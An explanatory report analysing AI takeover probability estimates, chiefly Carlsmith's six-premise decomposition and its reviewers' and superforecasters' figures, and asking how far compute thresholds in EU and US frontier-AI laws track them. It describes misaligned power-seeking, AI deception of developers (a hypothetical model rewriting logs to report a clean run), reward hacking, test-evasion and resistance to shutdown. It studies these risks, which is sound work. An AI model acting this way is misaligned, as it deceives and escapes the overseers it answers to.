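# Probability estimates of AI takeover and what training compute can tell us about them

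## What do these estimates measure, and what is a compute trigger?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Several researchers have estimated its probability by decomposition, which means splitting the outcome into steps, giving each step a probability and combining the numbers. The steps usually cover whether developers can build sufficiently capable systems, whether they have incentives to make those systems agentic (able to pursue goals through long series of actions with little supervision), whether it is hard to align the systems' objectives with their designers' intentions, whether someone deploys misaligned systems anyway, and whether the damage then grows into a permanent loss of human control. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who made the best-known of these estimates, describes the end point as the permanent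 disempowerment of nearly all humans.

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have passed laws for the most advanced AI models, and they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which models the laws cover. A compute trigger is a rule that imposes duties on a developer when training exceeds a set number of operations. How relevant such a trigger is to AI takeover depends on what each step of a takeover estimate is about and what the number of operations can tell us about that step.

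### Takeover, misuse and malfunction

In this report, AI takeover means misaligned power-seeking, in which problems with an AI's objectives lead it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, a person supplies the harmful aim, for example by asking a model to help make a pathogen. A general who seizes a country with the help of perfectly obedient AI systems is also misusing them. The result may be a tyranny, but it is not an AI takeover because a human runs it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise separates the risk that people misuse capable models from the risk that the models pursue misaligned objectives.

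An ordinary malfunction also differs from a takeover, because people can correct it once they notice it. A model that misreads a medical scan may cause terrible harm, but it does not act to preserve the error. A system that seeks power would tend to resist correction, because correction would take that power away. This is why forecasters treat the loss of control in these estimates as potentially permanent.

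New York has written a similar but coarser division into law. The State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, defines "catastrophic risk" by what a model might do: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Helping with weapons is a form of misuse, and evading control is the closest of these to takeover, though on a far smaller scale. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An event could meet that standard while leaving humans in control of the world, and a gradual takeover through many small transfers of authority might not count as a single incident.

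### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Each step of a decomposition, or premise, has a conditional probability: the chance that the step is true on the assumption that the earlier ones are. The chain rule combines them. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A traveller changes trains late in the evening. The first train runs late on 30% of nights, and when it does, the traveller misses the connection half the time. When both happen, there is a 20% chance that no other train leaves before morning. The chance that all three happen on a given night is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03, or 3%.

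The word "given" matters because the chance of missing the connection depends on whether the first train is late. Suppose the traveller also misses the connection on 2% of the nights when the first train is punctual. Over all nights, the chance of a missed connection is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164. Multiplying 0.3 by this overall figure would put the chance of a late train and a missed connection at about 5%, when the right answer is 15%. Forecasters of takeover can make the same mistake. To estimate how likely it is that someone deploys misaligned systems, they have to imagine a world in which capable agentic systems are feasible and aligned ones are hard to build, and judge how people would behave there.

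The chain rule is exact even when the steps are not independent, but modest differences in the probabilities assigned to each step can produce a large difference in the result. Five steps at 80% each multiply to about 33%, while five at 60% multiply to about 8%, so two people who differ by twenty points on every step reach estimates that differ by a factor of about four. The estimate changes in proportion to the probability of any single step, so a finding that raises one step from 40% to 80% and leaves the others unchanged doubles the estimate.

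The product also covers only the path that the steps describe. Our traveller could spend the night at the station because a strike cancelled the connection, even if the first train was on time, and the 3% doesn't include that possibility. Likewise, a decomposition of takeover gives the probability of takeover by one path, and any other path would add to the total probability.

### Capability and disposition

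Some premises concern capability, meaning what a system can do, while others concern disposition, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities (many authors write "propensity"). A system may be capable of an action and have no tendency to take it.

An AI takeover would require both the ability to gain control and the tendency to use that ability. Suppose two models score equally on every test of coding, planning and persuasion, and each mistakenly deletes a set of customer records while running overnight maintenance for a company. Both could alter the log so that the engineers would never notice, but one leaves the log intact and reports the deletion, while the other rewrites the log and reports a clean run. The two would still score the same on a test of log editing. To learn about a model's tendencies, an evaluator has to watch what it does when it has a chance to deceive, and a model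 that tends to deceive may behave well whenever it detects a test. A weak model may also be prone to deceive its operators but lack the skill to succeed.

The New York statute addresses both capability and disposition. A large developer must describe how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute addresses disposition in its list of "critical safety incidents", which includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours. The law therefore covers deceptive conduct only after it has happened, and only in models that already exceed the compute line.

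### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a whole training run. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

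Heim and Koessler use the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres some years ago, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about a thousand such chips a year, and 10^26 would take ten thousand. Real training runs need more chips because they do not sustain their peak speed.

Each increase of one in these exponents is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so 10^26 is ten times as much computation as 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes only around twenty months.

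Which computation counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data, then refine it, for example by fine-tuning it on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, before heavy use of reinforcement learning became common. Lawmakers instead included more than pre-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the New York definition counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

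Training compute does not include inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. A single answer uses far less compute than a training run, but the total across millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, British and former federal American thresholds in *Beyond Training* and found none that attaches a duty to inference. The US state definitions also count only training compute.

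### Compute triggers in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute trigger, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The triggers that now matter are in one European law, three state laws and a federal bill.

The European threshold is the lowest, at 10^25. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it, and the law presumes that a model above the threshold has such capabilities. The law therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability. A provider can contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it must then show,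 on the basis of the model's capabilities, that the model does not present a systemic risk. The article has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*), and the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable a year later. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. Ansari's September survey still gives 10^25.

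California, New York and Illinois set the compute trigger at 10^26 operations. The copy of California's SB 53 published by Counsel Stack defines a frontier model in nearly the same words as the New York text. California lawmakers had considered covering foundation models below that threshold but excluded them in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly analysis. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, and New York uses the same figure.

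Only California's law is in force, since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its audit and safety-framework duties do not apply until 1 January 2028.

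A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), could displace all three state laws. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the three laws as its targets. The bill keeps the 10^26 line. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a much stronger power than any in the New York law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise the compute line by regulation but not lower it, even though they must take into account gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred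 to two House committees, with no later action as of September. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Line (operations) | Status | Main duties | Source for duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risk, secure the model, report serious incidents | Heim and Koessler |
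| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Future of Privacy Forum |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Effective 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Effective 1 January 2027, in part 2028 | Disclose safety practices, report incidents, undergo independent audits | Morrison Foerster |
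| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Bill in House committees | Publish a safety framework, undergo audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders | Office of Rep. Trahan |

In every row, a count of operations is the main test of whether the duties apply to a model. The takeover estimates multiply several probabilities, and only some of those concern ability. One that clearly does is the probability that developers can build sufficiently capable systems. The difficulty of alignment concerns disposition, and the two models with the deleted records could have identical training compute. Whether companies build agentic systems and deploy misaligned ones depends on incentives, competition and how well they can detect misalignment. Whether the damage becomes permanent depends on what the systems can do and how people respond. It is therefore not obvious how much we can learn about the product of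 these probabilities from a threshold such as 10^26 operations, or how much of the risk comes from models above it.

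## How does Carlsmith's estimate divide the risk?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the path to catastrophe into six premises whose conditional probabilities multiply to about 5%. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy and chose 2070 as his end date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. Training compute is evidence for only one of the six probabilities, the chance that developers can build the relevant systems.

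### Feasibility and incentives

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, plan agentically and are strategically aware. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. For example, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

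AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans its moves but has no model of anything beyond the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it chooses its words to advance some objective. Several narrow programs that work together can count as a single APS system.

Carlsmith set the capability bar low to include every system whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he accepts that some systems above the bar might not be very threatening. A higher bar, such as machines that do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, would be less likely to be reached by 2070, but disaster would be more likely if it were reached. Two forecasters could therefore give different probabilities for feasibility and for the later steps and still agree on the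 product.

Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to his first premise, that it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems by 2070. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, made a compute-based forecast that started from the human brain and extrapolated scaling trends in machine learning. It gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. That term usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different milestone from an APS system, so Cotra's number supports Carlsmith's only indirectly.

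The other forecasts Carlsmith lists do not explicitly involve compute. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median probability of human-machine parity by 2040 was 54% in April 2021. Experts in a 2017 survey gave a median probability of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question's wording, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. Yet their median for "full automation of labor" by the same year was 3% or 10%. Carlsmith puts little weight on such inconsistent answers. He can imagine going somewhat below 65%, but a figure under 10% seems oddly confident to him, since the difficulty of forecasting is no reason to assume a low probability. He does not argue for his number at length and invites readers to substitute their own.

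Carlsmith estimates an 80% chance that, if APS systems are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them, mainly because they would be useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning an election all involve choosing actions for their consequences, often with little room for trial and error. Developers may also find that the cheapest way to automate many different jobs is to train one general planner and adapt it to each. Planning could also emerge unintentionally in a sophisticated system that developers optimised for something else, such as predicting text. Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives. In his sense, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables if those are the cheapest to make, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

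The remaining 20% reflects the possibility that people will automate the important tasks without APS systems. Translation and protein classification seem to need no strategic planning, and specialised tools often outperform general ones. Carlsmith also thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need. In 2021 it was unclear whether the best program for the strategy game StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected the game to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars also managed without much understanding of their surroundings.

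However, splitting a job among simple programs may still produce an agentic system. A company might automate its chief executive's work with one program that proposes plans, another that predicts how the plans would affect earnings and a third that predicts whether human judges would find the plans legal and ethical. The combination pursues the company's earnings even though no single program does, and Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner.

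Carlsmith therefore bases the 80% on arguments about what tasks require and examples of what existing systems could do without planning. Compute enters at most indirectly, through the idea that planning may emerge once training has made a system sophisticated enough, and he does not say how much training that would take.

### What "practically PS-aligned" means

The next premise is about alignment. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that loses money because it misjudges a share price is incompetent but not misaligned. If an AI running the electrical grid for two towns sends electricity to only one of them during storms because of a flaw in its objectives, its behaviour is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it is not trying to gain power. The behaviour would become misaligned power-seeking, the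 "PS" in Carlsmith's terms, if the system hacked into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted the engineers who tried to remove it.

Carlsmith expects flawed objectives to lead to power-seeking because power is useful for almost any objective, an idea known as instrumental convergence. OpenAI found a simple example when it trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps around them. The experiment shows that agents can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it, but these agents were simple and the designers appear to have been looking for tool use. Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. For instance, training might produce a system that pursues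 a flawed objective but never considers seizing power.

Circumstances also affect whether an agent seeks power. Carlsmith observes that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He therefore distinguishes two standards of alignment. A fully PS-aligned system would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. A practically PS-aligned system only has to avoid this on the inputs it will actually receive. In both cases, an input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended.

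An AI bookkeeper that would divert company money to rent extra servers for itself if it had the authority to make payments is not fully PS-aligned. But it is practically PS-aligned if the company never gives it that authority and it never comes across another opportunity. An upgrade that enables it to spot flaws in the bank's software could change this, even if its objectives and daily work stay the same, because it may then find an opportunity in messages that previously offered none. A new manager could have the same effect by giving it payment authority to save time. Practical alignment therefore depends on capability and circumstances as well as disposition, and the company controls some of those circumstances.

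Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to the premise that practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to develop than ones that are practically PS-misaligned but still at least superficially attractive to deploy. Because the premise compares two difficulties, it could be false even if alignment were very hard. For example, misaligned systems might behave so badly in tests that nobody would want to use them. Carlsmith worries more about systems that perform well in tests and seek power later.

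### Why alignment might be hard, and why 40%

One reason to expect difficulty is that developers usually shape a system's objectives with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In a boat-racing game, an AI that earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained with human feedback to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping it. Such problems are usually easy to fix in weak systems because people can see what went wrong. They are harder when a system's work is too complicated for people to judge or when the system can hide part of what it does.

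Training an AI on a perfect measure of success may still not give it the intended objective. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the arrow even in a maze where the exit is somewhere else. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like sex and status, which they now often pursue while using birth control.

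A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he measured each mutant's speed in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than their parents. Without being designed to deceive, the organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, then resumed outside it. Selection can therefore defeat a safety test, though this example doesn't show how often that would happen in APS systems. Carlsmith adds that developers understand little of how large models work and that an early mistake with a system that can copy itself may be impossible to undo.

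For these reasons he expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult. His probability is only 40% because developers do not need full alignment if they can control a system's capabilities and the situations it encounters. They could give it short-term objectives, which leave less time for a bid for power to succeed, restrict it to one field, or deny it opportunities to misbehave. Training that strongly penalises visible power-seeking might also greatly reduce the risk. To deceive developers successfully, a system must care about what happens after deployment, benefit from pretending and avoid detection, and Carlsmith is unsure how common that combination will be.

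The evidence for this premise comes from experiments on simple systems, analogies with evolution and human institutions, and reasoning about incentives. Carlsmith does not estimate how alignment varies with training compute. His closest remark is that developers can train bigger models even if they poorly understand how models work.

### From deployment to disempowerment

Assuming the first three premises are true, Carlsmith estimates a 65% chance that some deployed APS systems will encounter inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. One trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a thousand times the property damage threshold in New York's definition of catastrophic risk. However, Carlsmith adds up the damage from all such systems, while New York counts damage from a single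 incident.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans to explain why people might deploy dangerous systems. The chimpanzees live in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that would get them more. During a pandemic, it would be very hard to refuse their help, and politicians and companies that refused would lose to those that accepted. As more people learned to build such systems, the decision to deploy them would increasingly fall to the least careful builders. Carlsmith is pessimistic that countries would coordinate because of their experience with climate change, where each emitter benefits from an activity whose harms fall mostly on others.

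On the other side, Carlsmith expects several "warning shots", early and containable cases of power-seeking, before any that do a trillion dollars of damage. Misaligned systems may also have objectives too short-term, or abilities too limited, to do that much damage. The people who deploy them have strong reasons to avoid such a disaster, including lawsuits, lost sales and concern for their own families. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, cost the company around $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders. His evidence here is about decision-makers, markets and historical precedents.

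If the trillion-dollar damage occurs, Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that misaligned power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans. Many competing systems could cause this, just as many competing humans have disempowered chimpanzees. He does not assume that one system takes over the world or that AI abilities suddenly leap ahead.

Damage on that scale would suggest that earlier warnings had failed and that nobody had a reliable way to align advanced systems. People might still not respond adequately, because recognising a problem does not solve it, and more capable systems would get better at hiding misbehaviour. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a problem when Carlsmith wrote. But a trillion dollars of damage is also far short of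 the loss of human control. Power-seeking systems need money, infrastructure and often human help, and people using other AI systems would oppose them. Governments and the public have also held back from technologies such as human cloning, and nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States.

In this part of the report, a misaligned system would want computing power to run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new systems. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters how easily the system could hack, buy, rent or manufacture hardware. That depends on the machines available to it after its training. He connects training compute to this step in one footnote, which points out that if a system was very expensive to train, training an improved version could cost even more. This would slightly favour the humans, unless training became more efficient.

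Carlsmith gives a 95% probability to his final premise, that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The other 5% covers the possibility that the AI systems would create a good future themselves. Carlsmith doubts that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and adopt the right values, as some people expect, because a program designed to lose at chess would not start trying to win just because it became more intelligent. But he allows for other reasons for optimism, such as that the systems might be conscious and lead good lives. Compute has no bearing on this premise, which is a matter of moral philosophy.

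### Multiplying the six numbers

The calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | Compute-based forecast, other forecasts and surveys |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | What tasks require, examples of existing systems |
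| Aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% | Simple experiments, analogies, incentives |
| Deployed ones cause over $1 trillion of damage by seeking power | 65% | 13.5% | Decision-makers' incentives, precedents |
| This disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | Routes to power, human responses in the past |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Moral philosophy |

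The running product of Carlsmith's numbers gives a probability of about 13.5% for trillion-dollar damage by this path before 2070. His probability of takeover is the 5.4% in the fifth row, which leaves out the separate question of whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

If compute trends made everyone certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and the other probabilities stayed the same, the final estimate would rise from 5.1% to about 7.9%. The two premises at 40% have a much larger effect, together dividing the estimate by 6.25, while the uncertainty about feasibility divides it by about 1.5. In Carlsmith's decomposition, most of the disagreement that could change the estimate is therefore about matters for which he cites no compute evidence.

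Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Moderate differences on every premise are enough to produce that range. His own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with already worry about AI, which could bias his estimate upwards, and that very specific stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. He tried to allow for both, but only roughly.

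Because splitting a claim into more steps can push the product down, Carlsmith includes a version with only three premises. Feasibility stays at 65%. He gives 35% to alignment being difficult, slightly less than before, because this premise no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them fewer misaligned systems would seem attractive to deploy. He gives 20% to such systems disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.0455, which he rounds to 5%.

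The agreement between the two versions is only partly reassuring. The shorter version covers every scenario in the longer one, plus those without strong incentives, so its probability should be at least as high. Before rounding, however, it is about half a percentage point lower. The difference is trivial given the uncertainty, but it shows that these are rough judgements. Carlsmith doubts that the exercise removes much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

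The six premises also leave out some paths to the same outcome. A misaligned system that nobody wanted to deploy might escape from a laboratory. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, catastrophes in which misaligned systems cause permanent harm without seeking power, and anything that happens after 2070.

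### Carlsmith's later figures

In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but did not give new probabilities for the individual premises. Even certainty about feasibility would have raised the original product to only 7.9%, so he must also have raised at least one of the later probabilities or given more weight to scenarios outside the six premises.

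Carlsmith gave another estimate in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology being developed by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This is consistent with his 2022 estimate, but he gave no end date and did not break the figure down into premises. It may also include catastrophes that do not involve misaligned power-seeking.

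In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses made-up extinction probabilities of 50%, 60% and 10% to illustrate a race between two countries. They are not forecasts. The essay also gives compute a practical role that it lacks in his 2021 estimate. Frontier AI research, training and use all rely on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, and Carlsmith argues that this gives efforts to restrain AI development significant leverage.

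## Do forecasters disagree about capability or about the later steps?

The philosophers David Thorstad and Ben Levinstein both reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a 75% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. But Levinstein put the overall risk of catastrophe at 12%, and Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. The pattern is similar but less extreme among other forecasters, who disagree mostly about alignment, damage and the human response. When they disagree about capability, they tend to disagree more about how soon AI will far exceed human ability than about whether it will match it.

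### Carlsmith's reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked each reviewer to assign a probability to each of the six premises. Twelve reviewers' answers are public, and nine of those reviewers gave all six probabilities. The overall estimates below are the reviewers' own and do not always equal the product of their six probabilities.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Humans disempowered | Existential catastrophe | Overall | Main reason |
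|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Doubts instrumental convergence and permanent disempowerment |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Expects APS systems later; selecting against power-seeking may be easy |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Expects rivals and other AI systems to keep misaligned ones in check |
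| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Expects early warnings to prevent large failures |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | More hopeful about avoiding large failures |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | For comparison |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Thinks biases, not just costs and benefits, will affect deployment |
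| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Stresses the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, and that people may hand over power willingly |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Gives more weight to the danger of many actors building such systems |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | Expects APS systems around 2030 and a poor human response |

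Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gives 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. He wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Some researchers have tried to supply one with theorems about agents that pursue many different goals. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to these theorems and applies those challenges to two models, one of them by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

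Soares also reviewed Carlsmith's report and came to the opposite conclusion. He gave 85% to feasibility, 95% to alignment being hard, and 95% to existential catastrophe from the misaligned systems that people would then deploy. These multiply to roughly 77%. His row is incomplete because he merged the later premises. He expects people to respond so incompetently that they would probably fail even if alignment were not especially hard.

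Two other reviewers did not estimate every premise. The philosopher David Wallace gave feasibility only 10%, the lowest estimate for that premise, but gave 95% to trillion-dollar damage and 75% to disempowerment if the earlier premises held. He gave no number for the last premise and put the overall risk at 2%. The second anonymous reviewer skipped alignment difficulty and seems to have put feasibility above 99%, although the wording is ambiguous. This reviewer put the overall risk below 0.001% because they thought disempowerment was far less than 1% likely.

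In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) explains that he gave disempowerment half of Carlsmith's probability partly because he expects governments, specialised cyber-defence programs and other APS systems to resist a misaligned APS system. He compares such a system to China, his example of a powerful agent with bad objectives, which competitors keep in check even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He also thinks compute is unusually easy to restrict by force, since a navy can stop shipments of hardware and missiles can destroy data centres.

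Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems would not necessarily protect humans, just as competition among humans has not protected chimpanzees. He also doubted that control of compute would be enough, because a trained system might need only a small share of the world's compute to do something like build a bioweapon, and it could persuade people to give it more.

Aschenbrenner said his two main disagreements with the report were over correction (stopping a misaligned system before it disempowers people) and the final premise. But his 25% estimate for feasibility lowers the product of his probabilities by a factor of 2.6 relative to Carlsmith's, more than either of those disagreements does alone.

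### How much of the spread comes from each premise

The following calculation is this report's own. Logarithms turn the product of a reviewer's six probabilities, P, into a sum:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄ + log p₅ + log p₆

The differences between reviewers can then be divided among the premises:

share of premise i = Cov(log pᵢ, log P) ÷ Var(log P)

The variance, Var, measures how widely the products differ. The covariance, Cov, measures how much one premise's probability rises and falls with the product. A premise has a large share if people disagree widely about it and those with low products tend to give it low probabilities. The six shares always add up to 100%.

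The first column of results covers Carlsmith and the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six numbers. Multiplying each person's six numbers gives probabilities from 0.4% to 44%. The 44% is Kokotajlo's, but his stated estimate is 65%. He worries that multiplying many steps biases estimates downwards. The second column adds Thorstad.

| Premise | Share without Thorstad | Share with Thorstad |
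|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 20% | 1% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 47% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 17% | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% |
| Existential catastrophe | 11% | Under 1% |

Feasibility therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the spread. That share comes from two people, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, who gave low estimates of both feasibility and overall risk. Without them and Thorstad, feasibility's share falls to about zero.

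These reviews are several years old, and a reviewer who gave feasibility a 25% probability in 2021 might well give it a higher one today. But if all nine people in the first column became certain of feasibility and didn't change their other probabilities, the product of each person's probabilities would range from 1.4% to 57%, and the highest would still be about 40 times the lowest.

The shares are rough because they are based on only ten people, and Open Philanthropy did not pick its reviewers at random. One person with extreme numbers can also change the results a lot, because the logarithms treat a fall from 40% to 4% as equal to a fall from 4% to 0.4%. The calculation also leaves out people's reasoning, and two reviewers may have had different systems in mind when they judged whether APS systems were feasible.

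### The superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with strong records of accurate prediction, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have a group of superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities.

In the project's first round, in September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, worked alone. For the second round, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where other superforecasters joined in and participants could challenge one another and revise their answers. It reopened the questions for final updates in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

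| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including alignment. Their May 2023 medians for these premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. Between the two rounds, the medians moved further from Carlsmith's numbers on every premise, partly because new participants joined.

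The six May medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median overall forecast was 1%. These figures can differ because a product of medians need not equal the median of individual products, and because some people's overall forecasts did not match their own estimates for the premises. In the first round, one AI expert put the overall risk at 15%, although that person's six estimates multiply to about 0.4%. The first five premises cover takeover itself, and their May medians multiply to about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's figure.

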